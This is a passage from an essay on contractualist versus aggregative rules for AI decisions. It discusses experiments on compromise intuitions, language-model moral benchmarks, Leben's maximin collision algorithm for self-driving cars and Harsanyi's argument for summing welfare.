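In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding benefits across groups with multiplying them. They asked Americans to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size, for example by making medical visits cheaper or waiting times shorter. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has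 the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. The two rules gave different results in 162 of them, or about 0.8%. When the researchers drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the share was about 17%. Some participants saw charts that showed either the sum or the product as an area or a volume. Each condition had about 100 participants.

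When the rules disagreed, 54% of the answers from people without charts matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product, even when the chart was designed to make the sum easy to see. Participants also preferred the product to the minimum and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers without charts were right, not much better than guessing among three proposals.

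This is good evidence that people don't simply add up benefits when they look for a compromise, but weaker evidence for contractualism. Someone who thinks the hundredth dollar is worth less than the first could add up everyone's benefits and still prefer the equal cut. Asking for a compromise may also encourage people to look for something every group can accept. And minimax complaint doesn't clearly favour the equal cut, since the largest complaint against either proposal is $50 and only one group has that complaint against the unequal one. The study also never varied how many people stood to gain or lose, so it isn't evidence about how people weigh many headaches against a death.

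Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. GPT-4, a model from 2023, preferred the product to the sum more strongly than people did. But in the simpler scenarios, it often failed to choose the proposal that both rules ranked best, so something other than these rules was influencing its answers.

More recent tests suggest a different conclusion. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that language models allocating resources were strongly utilitarian by default, which often produced severe inequality, and that social persuasion easily changed their decisions. In *CORDA* (2026), all ten models tested diverted a trolley in more than 90% of runs, killing one person to save five, but most wouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others. Like the human trolley experiments, the CORDA results can't show whether the models would let small benefits add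 up.

Levine and colleagues suggest having several models debate as representatives of different stakeholders. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives a reason to check that such a simulated bargain doesn't turn into a utilitarian calculation. It found that models deliberating in groups of three were more willing than single models to endorse breaking a norm to increase total welfare, although the models in the experiment weren't representing anyone.

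### Collision rules for self-driving cars

Philosophers have worked out the consequences of these rules in most detail for self-driving cars. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposes that a car facing an unavoidable collision should estimate each person's chance of survival under each action, then do what self-interested people would agree to from a fair bargaining position. Following Rawls, Leben assumes that they would use maximin. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) illustrates this with a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall, endangering its one passenger:

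| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so Leben's algorithm makes it brake, although nearly three more people die on average if it does. It would also brake if there were forty pedestrians. If a pedestrian instead had a 0.01 chance after being hit and the passenger had a 0.05 chance after swerving, the car would swerve. The choice depends on a difference of four percentage points between the lowest chances.

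Minimax complaint gives the same result here, because swerving lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 0.98, while braking lowers each pedestrian's by only 0.94. But suppose a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, so that the passenger has only a 0.20 chance even if the car brakes. Leben's algorithm still protects the passenger, because the lowest chance anyone faces is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. Minimax complaint now favours swerving, because that would lower the passenger's chance by only 0.19, while braking would still lower each pedestrian's by 0.94. Leben's rule can therefore impose a large loss on several people to spare someone else a small one.

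When the lowest survival chances are tied, the programmer can't avoid Taurek's question of whether numbers count. Suppose braking endangers four people and swerving endangers one, and anyone endangered has a 0.05 chance of survival while everyone else has a 0.99 chance. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben breaks ties by removing the tied values and comparing the next lowest. If the program removes one 0.05 from each side, the next lowest value is 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so the car swerves and probably saves the four. If the program removes every 0.05, only 0.99 is left on both sides, and the car has to choose at random.

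Leben also considers the objection that people would have less reason to protect themselves, because the car favours whoever is most likely to die. He answers that such dilemmas are rare, and that precautions are useful the rest of the time. Another objection is that too many people die. Leben replies that any rule will have counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently, and that maximin looks more attractive to someone who doesn't know who they will be.

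Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we should reject Leben's answer. One possible reason comes from the figures in the table. If I am equally likely to be any of the five people, my chance of survival is about 79% if the car swerves and 24% if it brakes. It is hard to see why I would choose the lower chance merely to avoid a small possibility of being the worst off. So even if we accept that the rule should be one people would choose for their own sake without knowing their position, it needn't be maximin.

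In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving appointed by the German government took another approach. Its guidelines forbid cars to distinguish between people by features such as age or sex. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. Yet the commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It explained that if a program lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest of even those it will eventually harm, as long as nobody can yet identify them.

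This is an ex ante justification, and it resembles Taurek's account of the evacuation ship. But the two rules are hard to separate in practice, because a self-driving car in an emergency just follows its program. If it is programmed to hit one person rather than four, we can describe this as either reducing injuries or offsetting victims.

Researchers in Munich have developed an algorithm that distributes risk in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that the algorithm chooses among thousands of possible manoeuvres in a fraction of a second. Its principles include reducing total risk, giving priority to the people a collision could harm most, and treating people equally. Combining these principles avoids the extreme results of maximin, but the designers still have to decide how to weigh the principles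 when they conflict.

### Whether to maximise a sum instead

The main theoretical argument for adding up benefits comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences among uncertain prospects are consistent enough to represent by a utility function, and so are the AI system's. Suppose also that if everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system does too. Harsanyi proved that if people also share the same beliefs about what is likely, the system must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. He argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know who they would be should think every position equally likely.

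A contractualist can reject the requirement to follow everyone's preferences about gambles. Suppose two people can have 4 each for certain, or toss a coin so that one gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each expects 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the product of what they get is 16 without the toss and 10 with it. Levine and colleagues' formula averages this product over the possible outcomes, so it ranks the toss lower even though both people want it. Multiplying their expected gains instead would give 30.25 and favour the toss. Someone who judges ex post, by how things turn out for each person, can defend refusing the toss by pointing to whoever will lose it, but it is awkward to refuse on behalf of two people who both want it.

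Inconsistency is also more troubling for software than for a lifeguard. An AI system may generate and discard thousands of plans before it acts, and under minimax complaint the discarded plans can affect the choice. If we remove R from the four options, the third person can gain at most 4 instead of 5. The largest complaints against P and S are then both 3, and if we break the tie by the second-largest complaint, the system switches from S to P. Anyone who can add options to the list could therefore steer the system without proposing anything it would choose, which couldn't happen if the system added up gains.

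Sums are easier to measure too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that developers can approximately maximise total welfare from the comparisons people make in RLHF, given a certain model of how people answer. One comparison from each person isn't enough to maximise the product of people's welfare. If everyone is indifferent between two answers, about half will choose each, and the same happens if half love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. A system that compares complaints would need to know how strongly people feel and what each of them could have had instead. The paper suggests that slightly richer questions could solve much of this problem.

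*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives a practical reason to start with the sum of people's welfare when an algorithm has to protect their data. If one person's welfare is zero, the product and the minimum are both zero, however well everyone else does. This makes the result very sensitive to one person's record, which is what privacy methods try to prevent. A contractualist may think this sensitivity is a virtue, since one person's terrible loss should be able to change the decision, but it also means that one incorrect number can change it.

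On the other side, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people will probably never agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a related argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that current alignment methods, including RLHF, don't make an AI system's answers legitimate when people reasonably disagree about morality. Such disagreement is a good reason not to let a developer choose the scale alone, but not a reason to weigh individual complaints instead of adding up benefits, since judging whose complaint is stronger also requires comparing different people's losses. The Nash product depends less on how people's scales compare, because doubling all of one person's numbers never changes which option has the largest product.

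It also matters that the pedestrians never consented to share the road with the car, and that we can't ask them in the second before it hits them. Justifying the choice to each of them partly makes up for this, while telling one of them that the total benefit was higher may not. But imagined bargaining is a poor substitute for consent if it reproduces advantages some people already have. It does this when gains are measured from what people would have without an agreement, because someone with a good alternative can hold out for more. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose a version of Levine and colleagues' approach that centres on impartial deliberation.

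The best argument against maximising a sum is that AI systems can affect enough people to make Life vs Headaches a practical problem. Philosophers had to imagine the ten million headaches it would take to equal a death, but a popular chatbot may have a hundred million users. If a change to the chatbot would spare each of them an annoyance equal to one headache but lead to one user's death, maximising the sum would require making the change, because the total benefit would outweigh the death by ten to one.

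Collisions are different because everyone in danger stands to lose their life, so letting numbers count doesn't allow trivial benefits to outweigh anyone's claim. Limited aggregation fits both cases, since it would count the pedestrians' lives together against the passenger's and exclude the chatbot users' annoyance. None of the proposals for programming contractualism uses it, and its inconsistencies would be hard to remove from a system that makes many choices in a row.

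Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard that makes its choices right. Each person could have their own reasons to want a rule that counts numbers, as the members of Zhang's club do. A car could then decide by adding up benefits, and we could justify that procedure to each of them. This justification works best if everyone sometimes rides and sometimes walks. Like the islanders who lived permanently in the south, someone who usually cycles alone may do worse under a rule that favours groups.

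### One policy for millions of people

A human driver who leaves a cyclist slightly too little room takes a small risk with one person's life, but a company that programs its cars to do this makes the decision for everyone at once. Suppose ten million cars leave less room when overtaking, which shortens their trips but gives each of ten million cyclists an extra one-in-a-million risk of dying each year. About ten more cyclists will die each year as a result.

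The policy may be acceptable ex ante, but it looks much worse ex post, because the chance that at least one cyclist will die is about 99.995%. If ten million human drivers each made the same choice, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of killing anyone in a year. So the ex post view might forbid the company to do what it permits every driver to do, just as it distinguished between the state and the counties in Steuwer's example of the chemical in California's water. The number of people a single decision covers can matter more than the choice between the Nash product and the minimum.

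Cars that run the same software can also fail together, which raises the same problem as the gas that might kill every Californian. Suppose the new program instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fault that would kill ten thousand people. It again causes ten deaths a year on average, but the strongest ex post complaint is now only a thousandth of a death. It would be strange if the program were easier to justify because its fatal crashes would all happen at once.

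Software can also fail the same people every time. If a car's cameras reliably mistake one unusual kind of wheelchair for a shadow, the people who use that wheelchair are doomed in Steuwer's sense, even if nobody has discovered the fault. On the view that objective chances matter, they have a much stronger complaint than people who face an equally frequent but random error. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on Broome's theory of fairness, argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions when people's claims differ in strength. That may be a good way to share something scarce, but the company should fix the camera, because spreading its errors at random over all pedestrians would leave just as many people in danger.
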